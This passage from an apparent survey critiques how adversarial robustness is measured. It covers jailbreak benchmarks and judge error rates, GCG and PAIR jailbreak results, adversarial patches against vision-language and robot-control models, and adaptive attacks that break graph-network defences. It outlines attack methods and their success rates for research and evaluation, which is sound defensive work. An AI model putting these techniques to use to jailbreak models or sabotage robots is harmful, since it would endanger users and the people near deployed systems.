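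Three benchmarks from 2024 replaced this practice, including Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues' *JailbreakBench* (2024) and Souly, Lu and colleagues' *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024).

| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 510 (400 text, 110 with an image) | 100, plus 100 harmless ones on the same topics | 313 |
| Main judge | Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | Llama 3 70B with a custom prompt | A language model with a scoring rubric |
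| Verdict | Yes or no | Yes or no | Score from 0 to 1 |
| Agreement with people | 93.2% | 90.7% | Average error of 0.077 |

Each team measured agreement on its own set of replies, so the last row doesn't rank the judges.

HarmBench mainly addressed the difficulty of comparing results across papers. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers and found that reply length alone could change the success rate by up to 30% under phrase matching. Much of this effect probably arises because a longer reply has more chances to contain one of the listed phrases. They fixed the length at 512 tokens and always took the model's most likely next token (greedy decoding), so that a prompt gives the same reply each time.

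HarmBench also includes a trained judge, which was tested on awkward cases. On random harmless paragraphs, which should all count as failed attacks, the new judge was right 98.0% of the time and phrase matching 28.2%. HarmBench sets aside 410 of its requests for final tests. It also supplies a second judge for attacks that need feedback during the search, because an attack that gets feedback from the judge that scores it can end up exploiting that judge's mistakes.

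With 18 attacks and 33 models, Mazeika and colleagues found that every attack had a low success rate on at least one model and that every model did badly against at least one attack. Within model families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, they found no link between size and robustness. (The 110 requests with images also allow attacks through the picture, including adversarial patches.)

JailbreakBench includes harmless requests because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Chao and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B Chat refused more than 60% of them, while an undefended Vicuna refused 9%. They used greedy decoding, fixed replies at 150 tokens, and published the attack prompts and replies so that other researchers can rescore them.

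Their results for Llama 2 also show that a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. GCG succeeded on 3% of requests. A popular handwritten template and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, both succeeded on none. But an attack that combines a handwritten template with random search succeeded on 90%.

StrongREJECT asks whether the attacker got anything useful. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate for translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and found that the replies were mostly empty or incoherent. Their score for a reply is

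$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1, and the judge rates the other two from 1 to 5 before rescaling them to between 0 and 1. A reply that doesn't refuse and gets 2 for specific and 4 for convincing scores (0.25 + 0.75)/2 = 0.5.

StrongREJECT's rule differs from that of HarmBench, which counts a clear attempt to write malicious code as a success even if the code wouldn't run. The difference matters because jailbreaks seem to make models less capable. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained to comply with any request. The ones that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's score on 171 multiple-choice questions about harmless subjects. HarmBench's rule is better for testing whether a model still refuses as it was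 trained to, and StrongREJECT's is better for estimating how much help an attacker would get.

Souly and colleagues compared several judges with the median of five human ratings on 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overestimated success by 0.484 on average, the HarmBench judge by 0.013 and the StrongREJECT rubric by 0.012. Phrase matching's ranking of the jailbreaks also correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39).

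### How judge errors change a success rate

A judge that classifies most responses correctly can still be wrong about most of the successes it reports. Suppose an attack succeeds on 5% of 1,000 requests, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. It flags 45 of the 50 real successes and 95 of the 950 failures, for a total of 140 and a reported success rate of 14%. About two thirds of those reported successes are false. With the same judge, an attack that never worked would still have a reported success rate of 10%.

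A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can recover the true rate α from the measured rate m:

$$\alpha = \frac{m - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}} = \frac{0.14 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.05$$

These numbers are realistic. When Chao and colleagues tested six judges against the majority vote of three experts on 300 replies, GPT-4's error rates were almost exactly those in the example. The last column below applies each judge's error rates to an attack with a true success rate of 5%.

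| Judge | False positives | Missed successes | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 64.2% | 9.1% | 66% |
| HarmBench | 26.8% | 12.7% | 30% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 13.2% | 10.9% | 17% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11.6% | 5.5% | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 10.0% | 9.1% | 14% |
| Llama Guard | 9.0% | 60.9% | 11% |

The HarmBench judge agreed with the experts on 78.3% of these replies, compared with the 93.2% its developers reported. Chao and colleagues had included 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, and the judge wrongly flagged many of them. A judge's error rate therefore depends on the replies it is tested on, and a correction based on one set may fail on another.

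*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six jailbreak judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. On the first set, StrongREJECT's rubric agreed with the human labels 89.5% of the time and the HarmBench judge 88.3%. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each, reached 92.3%. The JADES team also built the first set, but JADES had the highest agreement on the second set too, at 95.2%.

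The second set contains 330 replies, none of them refusals, and only 73 are real successes. Labelling every reply a failure would therefore be 78% accurate. JailbreakBench's judging prompt was 85.5% accurate, but more than a third of the replies it labelled successes were failures. Mu ran all the prompt-based judges on the same underlying model, so these figures compare the methods and may not hold for the judges as released.

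*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with 6,642 human labels and finds that they do little better than chance. But the labels cover only replies that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. This excludes plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the near-chance accuracy isn't comparable with HarmBench's 93.2%.

The sample can still be used to measure false alarms. By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful and 5,205 harmless, so 78% of the flags were wrong. The percentages printed next to the counts are swapped, but the paper's other figures fit the counts better. Polling several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

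Judges' errors also seem to vary between attacks and models. Beyer and colleagues compared the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges on 5.27 million replies from 25 models under ten attacks. The gap between the attack success rates under the two judges varied widely, reaching 25 points for some attacks and 24 for some models. The study had no human labels for these replies, so the comparison can't show which judge was more accurate.

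### Success over repeated attempts

If every request has a 2% chance of succeeding on each try, the chance that a given request succeeds at least once in 100 independent tries is 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If instead 2% of requests always succeeded and the rest never did, the average would be the same, but only 2% of requests would succeed even after 100 tries each. Chouldechova and colleagues estimated the chance of success for each of 100 requests at different temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's replies are. The average stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the chances for individual requests became much more spread out. The average success rate on one try is therefore a poor predictor of the success rate over repeated tries. Tests that use greedy decoding can't show the effect of repetition, because the model gives the same reply each time.

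False positives also accumulate when an attack tests many prompts. If a judge mistakes 1% of harmless replies for successful attacks, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of reporting at least one success over 100 harmless replies. Beyer and colleagues therefore want papers to separate attacks that test one final prompt from those that test many, and to account for the judge's false positives when many are tested.

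In one comparison, *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects each attack's reported success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged replies that people confirmed. The correction reverses the ranking, moving Best-of-N, which can try up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request, from the highest success rate to the lowest. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

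Only part of the gain from repetition comes from judging errors. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a test in which researchers repeated harmful requests without changing them. The measured success rate was 100% with phrase matching, 50% with a language-model judge and about 42% with an informal reading by people. Tests of an attack therefore need a control in which the plain request gets the same number of tries. The paper also reports that changing the number and arrangement of attempts could reverse the ranking of two attacks.

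### One attack on one model

Researchers have reported success rates between 3% and 91% for GCG against Llama 2 7B Chat:

| Tested by | Requests | What counted as a success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 100 from AdvBench | A reasonable attempt to comply | 56% |
| Mazeika and colleagues | HarmBench | HarmBench judge, 512-token reply | 31.8% |
| Chao and colleagues | 100 from JailbreakBench | Llama 3 70B judge, 150-token reply | 3% |
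| Beyer and colleagues | 100 from HarmBench | Any suffix in 250 steps works | 91% |
| The same, with a token misplaced | 100 from HarmBench | Any suffix in 250 steps works | 63% |

Chao and colleagues attribute their low figure mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. Beyer and colleagues' figures are high at least partly because they tested the suffix after every step, which gives the attack up to 250 chances per request.

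The 28-point gap between the last two rows comes from a single whitespace token that Llama 2 puts at the start of every reply. If the researcher leaves this token out of the target opening, the search wastes computation working against it, and the model looks more robust than it is. The mistake isn't visible in the printed reply.

Beyer and colleagues also varied the set-up for Llama 3.1 8B. With Meta's recommended chat template (the fixed text around the user's message), GCG succeeded on 77% of 100 requests. A software library's default template raised this to 85%, and storing the model's weights at lower precision reduced it to 71%. With so few requests, differences of six or eight points could be partly due to chance. Leaving out the system prompt (the standing instructions before the conversation) reduced the rate to 47%, a drop too large to dismiss as chance.

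The efficiency of attacks is also difficult to compare, because the result depends on the unit. In JailbreakBench, PAIR made an average of 34 queries per request to Vicuna and GCG made 256,000. But PAIR has to generate full replies, and each token requires another run of a model. Beyer and colleagues estimate that PAIR can need 60,000 runs per request, about a quarter of GCG's total. Query counts can also leave out preparation. The random-search attack that broke Llama 2 needed only 25 queries on average, excluding those used to develop its template and starting suffix.

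A published success rate therefore has to come with:

- the number of attempts per request, and whether one success is enough;
- the temperature and sampling method;
- the length of the replies;
- the judge, with its error rates on a hand-checked sample from the same attack and model;
- the system prompt and chat template;
- the computing used, including preparation.

Standard benchmarks settle only some of these choices. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which uses paired evaluations to measure how well models resist jailbreaks, warns that choices other than the attacks themselves can still affect a benchmark's results.

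The number of requests also affects how precisely a test measures an attack's success rate. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. Beyer and colleagues tested the statistical significance of OpenAI's own comparison of o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published by Guan and colleagues in 2024. On StrongREJECT's 313 requests, an automated judge rated o1 safe on about 87.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 78.9%, a significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). When people checked the replies, the figures were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant (p ≈ 0.38).

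Beyer and colleagues read the automated figures off a chart. They also treated the two sets of replies as independent even though both models answered the same requests, so a paired test would have been better. They still accept the original paper's overall conclusion, because OpenAI had also tested the models on larger internal datasets.

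## Black-box, transfer and physical tests

An outsider who wants to fool a security camera or a warehouse robot usually can't read the model's weights, so they can't compute its gradients. They can still query the model and observe its outputs, or build the attack on a surrogate model and hope it transfers. A printed patch also has to work at whatever angle and in whatever light the camera sees it.

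### Random search with scores

The simplest way to attack without gradients is to try random changes and keep the ones that help. Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this with faint changes to an image. At each step, the attacker picks a random square and moves its pixel values as far from the original image as the attack allows, choosing up or down at random for each colour. The attacker then queries the model and subtracts the highest wrong-class score from the correct class's score. If this margin has fallen, the attacker keeps the change, and otherwise undoes it. The squares start large and shrink as the search goes on.

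Patch-RS, by mostly the same team, adapts the idea to adversarial patches. Some steps repaint a random square inside the patch, and others move the whole patch. The attacker again keeps only the changes that reduce the margin.

Random search attacks such as Patch-RS need no gradients, so a defence can't stop them by making gradients useless. But white-box attacks have generally outperformed Patch-RS on vision transformers, so a model that withstands Patch-RS may still be easy to break.

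### When the model returns only an answer

If a model returns only its predicted label, an attacker sees no change in the output until the attack succeeds, whereas the margin can change before then. One solution is to start with a large change to the input that already flips the label, then shrink that change while checking that the label stays wrong.

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words, which can give an attacker more information than a class label. Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, used only the model's written answers. They measured how much an answer had changed by comparing its meaning with that of the original answer or a target text, using the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Their attack is label-only in that it sees no confidence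 scores, but the similarity between texts provides a graded signal.

The attacker cuts the image into a 7×7 grid, blacks out each of the 49 squares in turn, and ranks them by how much the answer changes. The attacker then fills the most sensitive square with noise δ and tries K = 200 small random changes Δₖ to it. With φₖ = 1 for each change that moves the answer in the desired direction and 0 for the rest, the update is

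$$\delta' = \delta + \frac{\bar\Delta}{\lVert \bar\Delta \rVert}, \qquad \bar\Delta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\varphi_k \Delta_k$$

After up to 100 such steps, the attacker moves on to the next square, and stops at four squares, about 8% of the image.

The attack raised the average similarity between the models' answers and the target text "Unknown" from 0.37–0.52 to 0.80–0.88 on four open models, including BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5. Ai and colleagues count a targeted attack as successful when similarity is above 0.8. The averages on two commercial models, GPT-4V and Claude 3.5, were below that threshold, at 0.759 and 0.772. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures are weak evidence about current assistants.

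To control for occlusion, Ai and colleagues blacked out the chosen squares without adding an adversarial pattern. BLIP-2's answers then had a similarity of 0.928 to the originals, compared with 0.557 when the squares contained the pattern. Hiding part of the image therefore explains little of the effect.

The reported query count is harder to accept. The paper gives 150 queries for this attack, compared with more than 1,000 for a less successful score-based attack. But ranking the squares takes 49 queries and each update takes 200, so a single update would exceed the reported total. At the stated settings, working through one square would take about 20,000 queries, which matters to an attacker who pays per query or faces a rate limit. The comparison also can't show that labels are as useful as scores, since the attacks searched different parts of the image.

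Most of the experiments also limit each pixel's change to 16/255, which makes the squares fainter than ordinary adversarial patches. All the tests are digital, so they don't show whether a camera would pick up the pattern.

In *InfraPatch*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter measure of success for vision-language models, although their attack is white-box. They optimised a grey patch covering about 5% of each image to make ten models adapted to infrared images report a giraffe. They counted only images for which the model had not mentioned a giraffe without the patch, and for yes-or-no questions the answer had to change from a clear "no" to a clear "yes". The patches succeeded on 86% to 100% of images, depending on the model. The images were synthetic, and the team does not claim that the patches transfer or would work on a real thermal camera, which responds to heat rather than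 printed shades of grey.

### Attacking a surrogate

A transfer attack may need no queries to the tested model. Its success depends on how similarly the surrogate and the tested model process the input, so its success rate partly reflects the choice of surrogate. A failed transfer is weak evidence of robustness, because an attack built on a better surrogate might have worked.

Mahmood, Mahmood and van Dijk reported in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) that faint image changes designed to fool a convolutional network often failed against a transformer, and vice versa. This suggested that combining the two could protect a system against a black-box attacker. The same paper showed that a white-box attacker could break the combination by using the gradients of both models together. Its experiments used faint noise over the whole image, so they don't show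 how well visible patches transfer.

### Training a patch for the real world

A patch optimised for one exact view may fail when the camera moves. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which averages the loss over different positions, rotations and sizes of the patch. Brown and colleagues used it for the original adversarial patch. Suppose one pattern raises the loss by 3 when upright but lowers it by 2 when tilted, and another raises it by 1 in both views. An attacker who optimises only for the upright view would choose the first pattern. Averaged over both views, the first raises the loss by 0.5 and the second by 1, so an attacker who optimises the average would choose the second.

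The result depends on whether the random transformations resemble what the camera will capture. A printed patch will also rarely line up with a vision transformer's grid of image tokens, and Gu and colleagues found that misalignment makes patches less effective.

Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, used this method to make patches that could be worn on clothing. During optimisation, they rotated each patch by up to 20 degrees, scaled it to between 25% and 125% of its size, sheared it, varied its brightness and contrast, and added noise. They also bent the pattern to imitate creases in fabric, a technique from earlier attacks on convolutional person detectors. Then they tested whether four vision transformers, fine-tuned to tell people from other objects, would miss the people:

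| Tested model | People missed with the patch |
|---|---|
| ViT-B, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 40.04% |
| ViT-B, pre-trained on ImageNet-1k | 66.40% |
| DINOv3 | 65.17% |
| DINO | 99.97% |

The paper presents these results as transfer from convolutional networks to transformers. Its introduction describes making patches on YOLOv5, a convolutional detector, but its methods section describes optimising a patch on each transformer. The technique therefore transferred, but the success rates don't measure whether a finished patch does. The closest test of that is a single image, in which a patch made for one ViT-B model cut the other ViT-B's confidence from 99.35% to 30.28%.

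The patches were also very large, covering about 30% of the image at the start of training and 30–60% in the tests, at random positions on pictures cropped closely around a person. Such a patch can hide much of the person, and any plain square of that size might cause many misses. Cools and colleagues leave tests of printed patches and a comparison with random-noise patches to future work. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the adversarial pattern and how much from occlusion.

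The DINOv3 figure may also include misses that the patch didn't cause. One table lists a recall of 68.58% for that model, so it missed about 31% of people without any patch. If that applies to the attack test too, nearly half of the misses counted there might have happened anyway. Another table lists a clean accuracy of 94.20% for DINOv3, which would make the problem much smaller. The team also suggests that pre-training on more data made one ViT-B more robust than the other, but this is only a plausible guess because the comparison used one patch per model and different numbers of optimisation steps.

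### Patches on robot models

Tests on vision-language-action models more often include a noise patch. They mostly use LIBERO, a simulator with four suites of ten tasks each, such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. A run fails if the robot doesn't finish the task within a set number of steps. Task failure measures the consequence of an attack more directly than a wrong label does, since a robot may recover from a few bad movements.

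Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, attacked the image encoder, the part of the model that turns the camera image into vectors. Their patch has two aims. The first is to make each image token's vector differ from its clean version. The second is to disturb the match between the image and the written instruction, which they measure by

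$$L_{align} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left|\cos(p_i,w_j)-\cos(p_i',w_j)\right|$$

where pᵢ and pᵢ′ are the vectors of image token i without and with the patch, and wⱼ is the vector of word j in the instruction. The patch measures 50×50 pixels in a 224×224 image, or 5% of the area. Averaged over the four suites, the failure rates were:

| Tested model | No patch | Random noise | Adversarial patch |
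|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π₀ | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

The paper states that the patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate by about 74.7% over clean images and 53.0% over random noise. These are percentage points. In relative terms, failures roughly quadrupled compared with clean images. (The second figure should be 53.3, judging by the paper's own table.)

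A meaningless noise patch adds 21 points to OpenVLA's failure rate, so a study without this control would have overstated the adversarial pattern's effect. The remaining 53 points are strong evidence that the pattern itself does harm.

The attack by Xu, Koh and colleagues isn't fully black-box, because it needs the parameters of the tested model's encoder. It is "model-agnostic" in that the same recipe works on different models, but they made a separate patch for each one. Their test is most relevant to a robot whose developer took a public encoder and left it largely unchanged. For the two models that also have a camera on the robot's wrist, they put an independent patch in each camera's view. A real sticker would look different from the two cameras and might leave the wrist camera's view.

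### One patch for many robots

*When Robots Obey the Patch* describes a test closer to real transfer, in which one patch made on OpenVLA has to work on models the attacker never sees. The method assumes that the two models' image features are related by a linear map A, apart from a small error. If the patch shifts the surrogate's features by Δz, the shift Δg in the tested model is at least

$$\lVert \Delta g\rVert \geq \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\lVert \Delta z\rVert - \varepsilon$$

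where σ_min(A) is the least that A can stretch any vector and ε limits how much the error can change. The attacker therefore tries to shift the surrogate's features as far as possible.

If A nearly flattens some directions, σ_min(A) is close to zero and the inequality guarantees little. The paper reports that a linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the tested model's features, and that agreement was strongest in a few directions. This makes transfer plausible but doesn't show that the bound is useful, and a shift in features doesn't necessarily make a robot fail.

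The results varied enormously between models. The patch again covered 5% of the image, and the team made one version from simulated images and another from photographs of real robots. All these tests ran in simulation, including those the paper labels "physical". The task success rates were:

| Tested model | No patch | Patch from simulated images | Patch from real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four suites | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
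| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97.00% | 43.50% | 61.50% |
| π₀ | 92.00% | 86.00% | 83.50% |

OpenVLA-OFT is a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, so it started from the same weights as the surrogate. π₀ has a different architecture and different training data, and the patch barely affected it. These transfer tests did not include a noise patch for comparison. In tests by Xu, Koh and colleagues, random noise alone raised π₀'s failure rate by about 5 points, so any patch might have caused much of π₀'s drop of 6 to 8.5 points here. The drops of 35 to 92 points on OpenVLA-OFT are too large to explain that way.

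The part of the objective that shifts the features produced most of the attack's effect. With the patch made from real images, removing that part raised the single-suite models' success rate from 61.50% to 85.75%. Removing the part that draws attention to the patch raised it only to 62.50%, a difference well within chance for 400 runs. Patch size had a much larger effect, with a success rate of 79.75% when the patch covered 3% of the image and 20.75% when it covered 10%.

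### Pretending to be the robot's arm

Earlier patches against OpenVLA tended to look like parts of a robot arm, even though the attacks didn't optimize for this. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took this as a sign that the model has to find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. Their attack weakens the features of the real arm and makes the patch's features resemble an arm's. To create this resemblance, it alternates between matching the patch's features to words such as "claw" and matching them to the average features of the real arm.

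They made a patch using OpenVLA and photographs of real robots, then tested it in LIBERO on 12 models, four from each of three families. Their controls include a plain picture of a robot arm as well as random noise. The failure rates, averaged within each family, were:

| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA | CronusVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 5.1% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 31.9% | 6.9% | 9.6% |
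| Picture of an arm | 50.1% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Best earlier attack | 40.5% | 10.4% | 12.2% |
| VLA-Hijack | 99.8% | 73.5% | 17.8% |

The paper's headline failure rate is 63.68%, averaged over all 12 models. This is somewhat misleading because four of the models share the surrogate's architecture and fail almost every time. Over the other eight, the rate is 45.7%, compared with 8.2% for random noise. That is still a large effect, but most of it comes from the four UniVLA models, one of which failed only 17.8% of the time.

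The arm picture beat every earlier attack on average, which supports the idea that these models confuse the patch with the robot. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) reports an even stronger effect from adding an ordinary-looking second arm to the scene. OpenVLA's average success rate fell from 68% to 4%, and π₀'s from 92% to 45%. An attacker may therefore not need an optimised pattern, and a study that compares its patch only with random noise could miss this.

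Results from noise controls also differ between studies. A noise patch covering about 5% of the image raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 5 points in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, 6 in *VLA-Hijack* and 21 in the tests by Xu, Koh and colleagues. Differences in patch position or noise type might explain this. One study's noise result is therefore only a rough substitute for a missing control in another.

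### What the models have in common

A patch may transfer between two models because both have a weakness that comes from a shared encoder or shared training data. OpenVLA combines two public image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and Wang and colleagues note that vision-language-action models commonly use encoders of this kind. Many of the tested models were also trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations. None of these transfer studies varies the encoder while keeping the rest of the model and its training fixed, so they can't show whether transfer comes from the shared encoder, the shared data or something more general about robot models.

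The shared weakness matters for deployed robots whose models were fine-tuned from a public one. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a public model, makes a patch on it and uses the patch against a company that fine-tuned the same model on private data. The attacker needs neither the company's data nor its final weights. The results on OpenVLA-OFT suggest that this attack could work well. The results on π₀ and CronusVLA, where transfer was weak, are more relevant to a company that trained its own encoder on its own data.

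Weak transfer should give such a company only limited reassurance. Wang and colleagues optimised patches for π₀ on one task suite and tested them on all four. The VLA-Hijack method cut average success from 92% to 21%, while the method of Xu, Koh and colleagues left it at 82% and that of *When Robots Obey the Patch* left it at 76%. A patch made for π₀ can therefore make it fail, and its resistance to patches from OpenVLA may largely reflect a poor choice of surrogate.

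### Trials with real robots

Real-robot trials are few and small. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first patch attacks on OpenVLA reached an average failure rate of 100% in simulation but an attack success rate of just over 43% in real-world trials. The two rates may be based on different definitions of failure, but the gap is a reason not to treat simulated results as predictions of real-world ones.

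Wang and colleagues ran one of those early attacks on a real arm controlled by OpenVLA. The robot had to pick up a yellow toy duck and put it in a blue bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs without a patch and in 5 of 20 with one. This difference is too large to be luck, so a patch in front of a camera can stop a real robot from completing a task. But the trial covered only one task and one robot, and it didn't include a noise patch or a picture of an arm.

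*When Robots Obey the Patch* also describes runs of three tasks on a real robot, all of which failed with the patch in view. The team presents these runs as qualitative and gives no success rates for matching clean runs. It reports that moving the patch made no difference, which would help an attacker who can't choose exactly where a sticker goes. Twenty more runs with a printed noise patch of the same size would show how much of the failure comes from the pattern.

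## Re-testing defences with adaptive attacks

Jaccard-GCN defends a graph neural network by cleaning the graph before the network uses it. Earlier attacks tended to link nodes with little in common, so the defence deletes every edge whose two nodes share too few features. This works against those attacks, but an attacker who knows the rule can choose only edges that pass it. Mujkanovic and colleagues built a first working attack on Jaccard-GCN in about half an hour.

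A test that reuses attacks made for other models shows only whether a defence stops those attacks. An adaptive attack searches for inputs that get past this defence, so it gives a better estimate of the worst case.

### Early re-tests of image defences

Image researchers learned this first. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner showed that attackers could easily get past ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs. A year later, Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences and, by Mujkanovic and colleagues' count, broke seven that relied on hiding their gradients.

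In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences. *AutoDojo* (2026) points out that these had already been through adaptive tests, which evidently were too weak. A developer learns little from one failed adaptive attack, because it may have failed for reasons unrelated to the defence.

### Hidden gradients and other signs of a failed attack

A defence hides gradients when it makes them useless for an attacker's search without making the model robust. Suppose a model takes one pixel as input, rounds it to the nearest tenth, and makes an error once the rounded value reaches 0.5. The pixel starts at 0.42, and the attacker may move it by up to 0.05. Moving it to 0.47 would cause an error, because 0.47 rounds to 0.5. But a tiny change to 0.42 leaves the rounded value at 0.4, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent never moves the pixel.

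The attacker can solve this by assuming that rounding leaves the value unchanged, but only when computing the gradient. The gradient then points upwards, the search reaches 0.47, and the real model, which still rounds, makes the error. Researchers call this a straight-through gradient. Randomness and numerically unstable operations can also hide gradients. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (*AutoAdvExBench*, 2025) call hidden gradients the most common reason for incorrect claims of robustness.

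Some results should make a tester suspect the attack before crediting the defence:

- More steps don't help, or a single step does better than a hundred. An attacker who keeps the best input found so far can't do worse by searching longer.
- A larger budget leaves accuracy unchanged or raises it. With no limit at all, the attacker could replace the whole image, so accuracy should fall to about zero.
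- A black-box or transferred attack beats the white-box one, although a white-box attacker could have run the same attack.
- Random changes within the budget cause errors that the gradient search missed.

The sparse version of Patch-Fool showed the budget problem when DeiT-S's measured accuracy rose after the attacker gained more freedom.

On graphs, these signs are weaker evidence that a defence hides its gradients. When Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked single nodes, their best attack was usually a brute-force search that tried every possible edge flip without using gradients. This needn't mean that the defences hid their gradients, since a gradient only estimates the effect of flipping an edge. Still, a tester who used only gradients would have overestimated robustness.

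### Seven graph defences

Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published defences for graph neural networks and found that hardly any of their developers had run adaptive attacks. They sorted the defences by method and picked one from nearly every category, usually the most cited, before running any experiments:

| Defence | Method |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features |
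| SVD-GCN | Replaces the graph with a simplified approximation |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaner graph together with the network's weights |
| GRAND | Trains on randomly altered copies of the data and rewards consistent predictions |
| GNNGuard | Filters edges by node similarity in every layer |
| RGCN | Treats features as uncertain and gives uncertain ones less weight |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with a kind of median |

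They left out adversarial training, so their results say nothing about it.

Their method for building an adaptive attack has six steps:

1. Work out how the defence functions and which parts of the model it changes.
2. Probe for obvious weaknesses with transferred attacks and attacks that need no gradients.
3. Run a gradient attack on the defended model itself, starting with a cheap one and moving to stronger ones.
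4. Repair the gradients by replacing or removing any component that spoils them.
5. Choose an attack loss that doesn't waste budget on nodes the model already gets wrong.
6. Tune the attack's settings, such as the number of steps and the optimiser.

In step 4, the attacker searches on a modified model but must measure the result on the original one, with every part of the defence in place. Otherwise the attack would only show that the modified model is vulnerable.

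SVD-GCN needed the most inventive repair. Its developers had noticed that Nettack's changes mostly affect the fine detail of the adjacency matrix, so SVD-GCN keeps only the matrix's few strongest patterns and discards the rest. This low-rank approximation (LRA) defeats Nettack, which spends its budget on edges that then disappear. It also makes gradients very unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced it, during the search only, with

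$$\mathrm{LRA}(A+\delta A) \approx \mathrm{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W(A)$$

where A is the clean adjacency matrix, δA holds the attacker's changes and ∘ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. W(A) estimates how much of each possible edge would survive the simplification. For example, if one edge has a weight of 0.9 and another 0.05, the attacker should prefer the first unless the second would do more than 18 times as much damage at full strength.

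The first version of this attack took about three days to develop. It reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to 24% in one setting and 9% in another. When the attacker targeted the whole test set, changing 2% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 24%. By comparison, an undefended GCN tested by Geisler and colleagues still had 64.5% accuracy on Cora-ML after an attacker changed 10% of the edges.

SVD-GCN's developers had tried their own adaptive attack. It could make fractional changes throughout the matrix, which gives the attacker more freedom than the usual rules allow. It still did much less damage, evidently because its search was poor.

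Attacking ProGNN took more trial and error and less theory. The first attacks worked only if the defender trained with the same random seed as the attacker. Mujkanovic and colleagues solved this by training several copies with different seeds and picking one at random for each step of the search. They also dropped a computationally demanding part of the training loss and started from changes that had already worked against a plain GCN.

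### Robustness curves

A single budget can give a misleading picture of a defence, so Mujkanovic and colleagues measured accuracy over a range of budgets. At each budget they ran several attacks and kept the lowest accuracy. The resulting curve never rises as the budget grows, because an attacker can leave part of the budget unused. For example, if three attacks that change 5% of edges leave accuracy at 70%, 68% and 73%, the curve is at 68% for that budget. It stays at 68% for a budget of 7.5%, even if the best attack that changes 7.5% of edges leaves accuracy at 69%.

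The area under the curve condenses it into one number, and also penalises a defence that gives up a lot of clean accuracy. For attacks on single nodes, they took the area over budgets of up to twice the node's degree, by which point nearly every target had fallen. Global attacks have no such natural end, since accuracy keeps dropping at budgets no one would consider reasonable. They therefore stopped where the curve meets the accuracy of a simple network that ignores the graph (an MLP). Beyond that point, a defender would do better to throw the graph away. The measure, relative area under the curve, is

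$$\mathrm{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \left(c(b) - a_{\mathrm{MLP}}\right) db$$

where c(b) is the accuracy at budget b, a_MLP is the MLP's accuracy and b₀ is the budget at which the two meet. They rescale the result so that the MLP scores 0% and perfect accuracy 100%.

Suppose the MLP's accuracy is 60%. Defence A's accuracy falls in a straight line from 84% to 60% at a budget of 12%, and Defence B's falls in a straight line from 80% to 60% at 16%. Before rescaling, the areas above the MLP's accuracy are ½ × 24 × 12 = 144 for A and ½ × 20 × 16 = 160 for B. B scores higher, although A is more accurate at every budget up to about 5%. The curve shows that A is the better choice for someone who expects only small attacks.

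### What the graph re-test found

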